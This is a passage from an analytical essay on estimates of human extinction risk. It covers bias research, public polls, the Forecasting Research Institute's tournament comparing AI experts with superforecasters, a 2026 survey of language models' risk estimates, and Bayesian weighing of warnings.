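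But waiting for confirmation is sometimes reasonable, since about three quarters of US tornado warnings at the time were false alarms. Investigators also study the disasters that happened, so they mostly meet people who should have taken shelter sooner, not people who ignored a warning and were unharmed.

A siren also comes from a trusted authority and concerns the next few minutes, while warnings of human extinction come from experts who disagree with each other and concern a period of decades. Studies of disaster warnings measure how quickly people act, so they can't show whether someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% would put it at 5% without normalcy bias.

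### Optimism bias

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect one's own future to be better than the evidence justifies. In the classic 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely to enjoy the good events and less likely to suffer the bad ones. For example, they put their chance of a heart attack before age 40 about 38% below average.

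Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that such results can appear even if nobody is optimistic. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 will get a disease, and everyone knows who they are. The average risk is 1%. The 990 healthy people correctly say that their risk is 100% below average. The other 10 face 100 times the average risk, but the highest answer on Weinstein's form was five times the average, or 400% above it. The group's mean answer is therefore 95% below average, even though everyone answers as accurately as the form allows.

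Tali Sharot and two colleagues (2011) asked 19 volunteers to estimate their chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, told them the average person's chance, and later asked again. The volunteers changed their estimates more when the average was below their first guess than when it was above.

Punit Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) called this result a statistical artefact. Suppose a woman believes that 40% of people get a certain illness, but puts her own risk at 20% because she lives healthily. Researchers tell her that the average risk is 30%, and count this as bad news because it is higher than 20%. For her it is good news, because the illness is rarer than she thought, so she sensibly lowers her own estimate to 15%. The researchers would then conclude that she had ignored bad news. Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own. Sharot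 and a colleague replied in 2017 that the effect survives better controls, and the dispute remains unsettled.

Forecasts that researchers can compare with outcomes are better evidence of optimism. Yudkowsky describes a study in which students predicted when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case prediction.

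None of these studies shows that people underestimate the risk of extinction. Weinstein's kind of optimism is the belief that a danger will strike others instead, as when a student thinks heart attacks happen to other people. Extinction would kill everyone, so this optimism, even if it is real, gives us no reason to adjust estimates of extinction risk.

### Scope neglect and how bad extinction seems

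Scope neglect is the failure to care much more about a problem when it is much larger. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) told three groups that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drown in oil ponds each year, and asked how much they would pay for nets to prevent this. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

The wording of the questionnaires explains some of this, because they also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, which all sound small. Exxon funded the research while it faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on dead wildlife. But other studies have found something similar for human lives. In one that Yudkowsky cites, when the stated risk of death from drinking water rose by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only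 by a factor of four.

Scope neglect affects how bad an outcome seems, not how likely it seems. Someone who would pay $80 to save drowning birds, however many there were, may still know the exact number. Similarly, a person could correctly put the risk of extinction at 5% and feel no more troubled by it than by a 5% risk of a disaster that kills a million people. Scope neglect could therefore explain why society spends little on preventing extinction, but it isn't a reason to raise a low estimate of the risk.

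Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test how people judge extinction itself. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most put them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people which step is worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Anyone who chooses the second step thinks extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because it also ends humanity's future.

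| Version of the question | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| No further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The increase for sterilisation in the US was small and could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the future unless someone mentions it. This is plausible, since one short reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries. The last version is weaker evidence of neglect because it changed the facts as well as people's attention. Someone who expects a mediocre future can reasonably answer differently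 when promised a utopia.

Of 28 people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without being prompted. People may therefore join the field partly because they care more about the distant future, and not only because they think the risk is high. Selection for that concern would change the field's values without raising its risk estimates.

### How high the public's estimates are

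The whole counter-charge assumes that outsiders give low estimates. Members of the public often don't.

*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) surveyed 2,073 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia in early 2013. Of these, 24% put the chance that humans would be "wiped out" within 100 years at 50% or more. The mean estimate was about 25%, higher than the 19% median from the Oxford conference five years earlier. Americans were more worried than the British, and young adults more than people born before 1946.

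More recent surveys have found lower but still substantial medians. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 5% for extinction this century in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese one. These were small online samples of 143 to 251 people. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that the research group Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15% among Americans for extinction from AI alone by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, so the median does not show that a large group thought it very unlikely.

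Other pollsters ask how concerned people are instead of asking for a probability. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Their answers don't measure how likely they think this is, since a parent can be very concerned about a 1% risk to a child.

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked about likelihood directly. In October 2025 the pollsters asked 1,770 US adults whether various predictions about AI would come true "at some point in the future":

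| Prediction | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% | 36% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 63% | 37% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% | 39% |
| AI will help solve problems such as curing cancer | 60% | 40% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% | 47% |

The poll doesn't show that most Americans expect to die this way, because the question had no deadline. In a 2004 web survey that Randle and Eckersley cite, many of the people who expected human extinction thought it was at least 500 years away. The poll's answers are also hard to reconcile. At least 24% of respondents must have said both that AI will probably never surpass human intelligence and that it will probably become too advanced to control (61 + 63 − 100). Only 47% thought AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative,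 although 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

A majority called every prediction likely, so some respondents may have been inclined to agree with whatever they read. The 53% is good evidence that many Americans find the idea believable, but we can infer little from it about what probability they would give it.

The charge that bias leads outsiders to underestimate catastrophe doesn't fit the public well, because the very low estimates come from sceptical researchers and superforecasters. The classic studies of bias didn't test these groups. They mostly tested students and other volunteers. Superforecasters may be biased about extinction despite their record, but showing that would require a study of superforecasters.

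### Reasons the public's answers may be too high

Some biases raise outsiders' estimates. The availability heuristic, which makes memorable events seem likely, is the best documented. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that the errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each kind of death.

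Availability could lower estimates of extinction because nobody remembers a real one, as Yudkowsky pointed out, or raise them because almost everyone has seen a fictional one. News about war or AI may also affect them. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war. Nuclear war is both a serious danger and a familiar one, so we can't tell from this result how much of the worry comes from familiarity.

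People also use numbers loosely. Some may write 5% when they mean "unlikely", which could help explain why the public's median for extinction fell so sharply when researchers changed the format. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that others write 50% when they mean "I have no idea". In Randle and Eckersley's survey, 24% chose 50% or more but only 10% chose 70% or more. So over half of those who seemed very worried chose 50% or 60%, and some of them may have had no opinion.

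The survey's scale made small probabilities hard to express. It had eleven points, roughly ten percentage points apart, so someone who thought the risk was 3% had to choose between almost no chance and about 10%. An article about the study, republished by Climate Code Red (2015), cautions against treating the answers as assessments of specific risks.

Careless answers also raise the mean, because nobody can give an answer below zero. If 100 people believe the risk is 0.1%, but ten of them misread the question and write 50%, the mean is about 5%. The median stays at 0.1%, so carelessness by a minority can't explain a high median, though a widespread habit of writing 5% to mean "unlikely" can.

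Very low estimates are also suspect. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong about 10% of the time. This is a good reason to doubt someone who instinctively puts the odds against an unfamiliar danger at a million to one. The same doubt doesn't apply to numbers calculated from solid data, such as the odds of winning a lottery.

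### Whether the bias is in belief, attention or action

People who state a high probability of extinction may rarely think about it. Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. They estimate that 9% of the public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov gave people a list in 2023, 17% chose AI, even though they seem to have chosen fewer answers each than Elsey and Moss's respondents gave.

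Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or they may think of it and fear looking silly. Only the first would be a failure of attention. The second resembles the embarrassment that discourages some experts from giving high estimates in public.

People also have nearer dangers to worry about. In a more recent YouGov poll, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned about extinction, so this worry isn't limited to people who know little about technology.

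Coleman and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether beliefs affect priorities. Their American participants ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight goals for society, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction at 5% but said it would have to reach 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. In China, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%.

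A person can consistently believe in a 5% risk and still think that hospitals should come first. But some answers were hard to reconcile. When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. People seem to agree more readily that preventing extinction is important when they don't have to give anything up for it.

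Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5% but didn't change how participants ranked extinction against other problems. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. The training didn't change their priorities either, and their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, compared with 12% among untrained participants.

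The researchers' data give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction over other problems, the untrained or unprompted group averaged 0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 in March. The samples and the preceding questions differed, so priorities may depend on the survey almost as much as probability estimates do.

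Inaction is also weak evidence that people secretly think the risk is small. Coleman and colleagues asked how much various groups could do to reduce the risk, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.8 and ordinary citizens scored 3.0. A teacher who believes in a 10% risk and goes on teaching may think there is nothing useful a teacher can do.

Woocher (2008) reviewed psychological research for people who try to give early warning of wars. He concluded that analysts will tend to overestimate the risks, and that policymakers will tend to resist preventive action because they would rather gamble on a larger loss later than accept a certain one now. He inferred this from general research on bias, not from a count of past warnings. If he is right, a government could accept an inflated estimate and still do too little about the danger.

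## What happens when different groups answer the same question

Specialists, superforecasters and the public usually answer different surveys, so their estimates may differ because of the wording rather than their beliefs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute removed much of this problem by asking specialists and superforecasters the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and asking members of the public about the same risks in a separate survey.

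### How the tournament worked

Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers spent about six months on definitions, some of them three pages long. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the Black Death would not have counted as a catastrophe, because it killed about a fifth of humanity over several decades.

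From June to October 2022, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters. The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Experts joined teams of experts, and superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters. They discussed the questions and could revise their answers.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
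4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own a last time.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, and a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on topics such as the cost of training AI systems.

For the short-range questions, the organisers set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. They could not sensibly pay for accuracy about 2100, so they used a method called reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants first gave their own belief, with no reward, and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Participants could earn money if those predictions came close. The organisers also offered cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful.

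FRI's main results use the unrewarded beliefs, so participants had no direct financial reason to give a high or low number for extinction. Some may still have cared how their number looked to their team.

### Where experts and superforecasters disagreed

These are the median answers. In the rows about AI, "experts" means AI specialists only.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
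|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | – |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | – |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |

The public's answers fall between those of the other two groups, but they dropped to one in many millions when FRI changed the response format.

Dividing each group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate gives a rough idea of where the groups disagree. The experts' figures imply that a catastrophe would have about a 30% chance of causing extinction (6/20), while the superforecasters' figures imply about 11% (1/9). Slightly more than half of the sixfold gap on extinction therefore comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is to cause extinction. For AI, the implied chances are much closer, at 25% and 18%, so the two groups disagree mainly about how likely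 AI is to cause a catastrophe.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about how AI would develop than about how it would affect the world. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. For an AI system that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the median expert's forecast was 2038 and the median superforecaster's was 2050. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

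After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as humans across most tasks) would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose only to 1%, according to Astral Codex Ten. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive in time therefore explain only part of their low estimates.

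The gap also depends on the date. For extinction caused by AI, the experts' median was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 (0.02% and 0.0001%), 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, though the gap grew from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Karger thinks the choice between ratios and differences depends on the decision. Multiplying the probability by the harm from the disaster gives a result eight times as large with the experts' estimate for 2100, but a decision that depends only on whether the risk is below 5% would be the same with either group's estimate.

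### The spread inside each group

The individual answers FRI published vary far more within each group than the medians do between groups. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. At least a tenth of them put the risk below one in 5 million.

Two of the 29 AI experts gave estimates orders of magnitude lower than everyone else's. The rest were spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The eightfold gap between the two medians is small compared with that range. Knowing that someone is an AI expert tells you that their estimate is probably higher than a superforecaster's, but very little about what it is.

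The 15 specialists in existential risk in general agreed with each other more closely than the other groups did, but their estimates for AI still varied by a factor of ten to a hundred. They may agree because they have studied the same evidence, or because they are a small group who read each other's work.

The margin of error around a median doesn't show this spread. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that, for total extinction risk, the top of the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval was only about twice the bottom. Another explained that the interval is for the median superforecaster's answer. It can be narrow even if the superforecasters disagree widely, and it doesn't measure how far the median might be from the truth.

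### Do specialists overrate their own hazard?

If people specialize in a risk because they already fear it, AI specialists should be unusually worried about AI but not about nuclear war, and the reverse should be true of nuclear specialists. If the whole field attracts worriers, its specialists should give high estimates for every risk. The XPT is one of the few studies that can help distinguish between these explanations, because all its participants estimated every risk.

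At first sight, the comparison with superforecasters suggests selection by topic:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' median is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI specialists) | 3% | 0.38% | 8 times |
| Nuclear war (nuclear specialists) | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 times |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids (all experts) | 0.004% | about 0.004% | no difference |

Karger had thought that experts might be worse at estimating small probabilities, in which case their estimates would have been higher for every risk. But they agreed with superforecasters about natural causes, which counts against that explanation. He thinks the two groups agreed there because asteroid impacts have a long record.

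Another possible reason is selection by topic. The organisers recruited specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and climate change, so most of the experts who estimated the risk from asteroids had not chosen to specialise in asteroids. Such selection would produce a large gap for AI and nuclear war and none for natural causes, which matches the results.

Climate change is a better test, since climate specialists did choose their subject. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, experts and superforecasters largely agreed on how much the planet would warm. They were also fairly close on the chance of a severe natural plague, at 8% for experts and 4% for superforecasters, both well below the 20% or so that Alexander calculated from past centuries. Where there are good data, specialists don't seem to exaggerate the risks they study much, though neither of these questions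 was about extinction.

The evidence for general worry is stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The specialists in existential risk as a whole gave estimates for nuclear extinction similar to those of the nuclear specialists. Alexander reports that the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI ranged from 0.3% to 5%, so some other group of specialists seems to have been more worried about AI than the AI specialists were.

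Karger gave two other explanations for the correlation between risks. People may differ in how fragile they think civilisation is, and that belief, which could be reasonable, would affect all their estimates. Or they may expect AI to make engineered pandemics and nuclear war more likely, so one belief about AI raises all three estimates. He said it was impossible to separate a gloomy temperament from a sound belief that the risks are connected. All of these explanations fit the data better than the idea that specialists worry only about their own hazard.

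### How each group came to be there

Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran with US government funding. Over a year or two, contestants gave probabilities on questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in a country. The researchers scored the answers and identified the most accurate contestants, who have generally stayed accurate on similar questions since.

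Choosing superforecasters by their track record selects for skill at questions that resolve within about two years. According to Karger, most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from events with probabilities between 20% and 80%. A superforecaster's record is therefore weak evidence of whether they can tell a 1% risk from one in a million. Selecting this way may also favour people who expect things to stay much as they are, because things usually do over a year or two. That expectation would lower their estimates of any unprecedented disaster, whether or not the disaster was likely.

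Karger calls the experts "a convenience sample." FRI contacted people in universities, companies and think tanks, asked them to pass the invitation on, and got about 500 applications. Two analysts used each applicant's publications and work history to judge whether they were an expert, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers accepted more AI specialists than climate specialists because more of the questions were about AI.

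Many of the experts came from the community that established existential risk as a subject. According to a commenter quoting the full report, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Karger thought the experts were perhaps younger than people would expect. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, wrote that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants.

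The 42% figure makes it plausible that recruitment explains some of the gap. But the experts did not just repeat the community's usual numbers. Their 0.55% estimate for nuclear extinction was over five times Toby Ord's 0.1%, even though his figure covered more than extinction. Ord also rated engineered pandemics about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought they were about one-seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

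Participation was also voluntary. Karger said that three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and they preferred to do crosswords or read a book. If other superforecasters declined for the same reason, the ones who joined were more worried than superforecasters in general. He suspected that some of the most worried experts were missing too, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Both effects would narrow the gap between the groups, so the true gap could be wider than the one in the table.

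A commenter on the institute's announcement argued the opposite about experts. Forecasting for four months is a familiar hobby for superforecasters but a strange use of time for a busy academic, so the academics who agree to it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. As evidence, the commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, but this could just as well mean that the experts had less spare time. A personality test would be a fairly easy way to check whether the experts were unusually open to such ideas.

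Groups with good forecasting records can give very different estimates. In summer 2022, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance to a catastrophe very similar to the XPT's, for which the superforecasters' median was 9%. Both groups have good records, so a good record alone does not explain why the superforecasters' estimates were so low. Alexander suggests that Metaculus is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk.

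### Why neither side moved

The AI experts' first-stage median for extinction caused by AI was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. Two people who start with those estimates and consider each other equally well informed should each treat the other's view as evidence. If they give it the same weight as their own, they will meet at about 1.8% (the midpoint in log-odds). The experts finished at 3%, but the superforecasters moved slightly away from them, to 0.38%.

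The experts' estimate halved, but the ratio between the two groups' estimates fell only from 12 to 8. Karger warned against making much of the halving, because many more experts than superforecasters had dropped out and the group at the end was not the same as the one at the beginning. He thought that those who left would probably not have changed their minds much, and that news about work on AI safety could also have reassured the experts.

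Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement "would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents," people who revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. They cite as evidence that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones.

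That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. And if people are freer to believe what they like when their forecasts won't be checked soon, that applies equally to a superforecaster who puts the risk at one in a billion.

Participants gave more ordinary reasons. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he met thought recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant wrote that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten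 what he had been thinking.

Karger read the discussions as they happened. Some were excellent, and others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." In some exchanges, an expert would cite Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would stall.

The reading material may also have kept participants' estimates close to earlier ones. For the question about AI, the organisers supplied seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that people treated Ord's 10% as the pessimists' position and didn't want to go above it. If so, the experts gave more moderate estimates than they otherwise would have.

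More discussion may not have helped much. FRI later gave a smaller group far more time to discuss only AI, and they hardly converged either. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it asked a few XPT participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and they mostly didn't.

The two groups agreed much more about how to allocate resources. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who puts the risk from AI at 0.38% may still think it gets too little attention.

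### People who were good at predicting others

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the tournament participants with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For extinction caused by AI, the median among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure was 0.088%, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

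An earlier experiment gives some reason to take this skill seriously. Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and asked them short-range questions. The first group had no incentive, the second earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first.

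But this experiment showed that people think harder when they are paid to predict a well-informed group's answers. It didn't test whether the people who are best at predicting others' answers are also best at judging the risk of extinction.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which gives an advantage to anyone whose view is already close to the group's. Suppose one participant believes the risk is 0.3% and guesses that superforecasters will say 0.4%. Another believes it is 30% and guesses 5%, allowing for a good deal of disagreement. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so the first participant will score much better, even if the true risk is 30%. Some of the link between low estimates and skill at predicting others may therefore exist because half of the people being predicted gave low estimates.

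### Three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

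Both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
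| The score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less surprised by each of the four events. All four happened because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to a single event than to four independent ones. A single event with the average probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1, while four independent events would favour it by about 65 to 1 (the product of the four ratios).

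The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only in the field that did change quickly.

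Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, so there is no reason to prefer their extinction estimates just because they lie between the other two groups'.

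The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Accuracy so far therefore gives almost no basis for choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

People who disagreed about extinction had made similar short-range forecasts, so the outcomes could do little to show who was more accurate. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their median answers to short-range questions hardly differed. Someone can also be right that AI will improve quickly but wrong that it will be dangerous, since the danger depends on what AI systems try to do and how governments and companies respond.

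Even humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to show which estimate is right. Suppose someone thinks the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be right, and humanity survives. The chance of survival was 97% by the experts' estimate and 99.62% by the superforecasters', so this person's confidence in the superforecasters' estimate should rise only from 50% to 50.7%.

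More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. Such a declaration would further support the experts' view of AI progress, but again would not directly support their view of extinction.

### A standing panel

In 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters that can track changes in opinion, which a single tournament can't. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the results of its April and May survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

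In the later survey, the experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives by 2100, was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The surveys used different definitions and participants, so their dates can't be compared directly, but in the later one the superforecasters no longer expected very capable AI to arrive later than the experts did.

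These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and someone can accept an earlier date without expecting extinction. Even when asked to assume AGI by 2070, the XPT's superforecasters put the probability of extinction caused by AI at only 1%. Both groups may still be too cautious about capabilities. FRI said in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

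### Asking the machines

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put the question to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The wording came from the 2023 ESPAI, so the answers can be set beside those of the AI researchers:

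| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

In 88% of their answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. They rarely named malicious use or careless organisations.

Kauk concluded that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, so their agreement should not be read as agreement among 241 new experts. Language models learn from large collections of human writing, which probably include the published surveys and the arguments about them. Developers then train the models further to give answers they consider suitable. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

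If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, which is only a guess, the earlier formula for the effective number of opinions makes all 241 together worth 1.1 independent opinions. They would add even less to the human estimates, because the models' errors are probably correlated with the errors in those too. Including the models in an average of experts would therefore probably count some of the same opinions twice.

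The narrow range could also mislead people who ask a chatbot about the risk. Human experts disagree widely, but someone who asks three different models will probably get an answer close to 10% each time and may think the matter is fairly settled. If that person later repeats the number in a survey, it will be counted as a human opinion.

Some of the results are harder to explain as an average of human writing. The models' estimates rose with price, from about 7% for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to about 13% at $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates may reflect better reasoning about the danger, or they may just reproduce more of what worried people have written. If capability raised the estimates, newer models should give higher ones than older models at the same price. Kauk found no clear increase with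 release date, only that newer models' estimates were closer together.

Kauk suggests testing whether models trained on text without the published numbers still give similar estimates. If their estimates still clustered around 10%, copying the published numbers could not explain it, although the models would still have learned from human arguments about AI.

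## Whether facts about the estimators should change our credence

A worried specialist could accept every finding about who makes the estimates and reply that none of them concerns the danger itself. Whether an engineered virus could kill everyone depends on biology, not on who funds the biologist. Dismissing a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though daydreams are a poor way to learn chemistry.

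An estimator's background doesn't refute her arguments. If a biologist argues that a virus could spread for weeks before its victims feel ill, her dependence on grants for pandemic research doesn't show that she is wrong. But if she says only that she puts the risk of extinction at 10%, she is asking people to trust her judgment, and they can reasonably ask what shaped it.

Most published estimates mix the two. An estimator may give fifty pages of argument and then a number, but usually gets from the argument to the number by judgment alone.

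### How much a warning is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to weigh testimony. The likelihood ratio of a warning is the chance of hearing it if the risk is high, divided by the chance of hearing it if the risk is low. A reader who hears the warning should convert their credence to odds and multiply:

odds after the warning = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader has a 5% credence (odds of 1 to 19) that a newly described hazard is serious. A scientist who has studied the hazard then either warns about it or says it is nothing to worry about.

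| Who is speaking | Chance of a warning if the hazard is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Reader's credence after a warning | Reader's credence after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist with no prior leaning | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| A scientist who was already worried | 99% | 66% | 7% | 0.15% |

The first scientist's warning has a likelihood ratio of 9. The second scientist's warning has a ratio of only 1.5, because she would probably have given it even if it were false.

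Selection therefore weakens a warning, but it doesn't turn it into evidence of safety. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the scientist warned more often about harmless hazards than about serious ones. A reader who trusted her fully and went up to 32% should come back down to 7% on learning that she was worried from the start, but would be wrong to go below 5%.

The same leaning also makes her reassurances more informative. If someone who worries about nearly everything calls a hazard harmless, the reader's credence in the risk should fall further than if an unbiased colleague had said the same.

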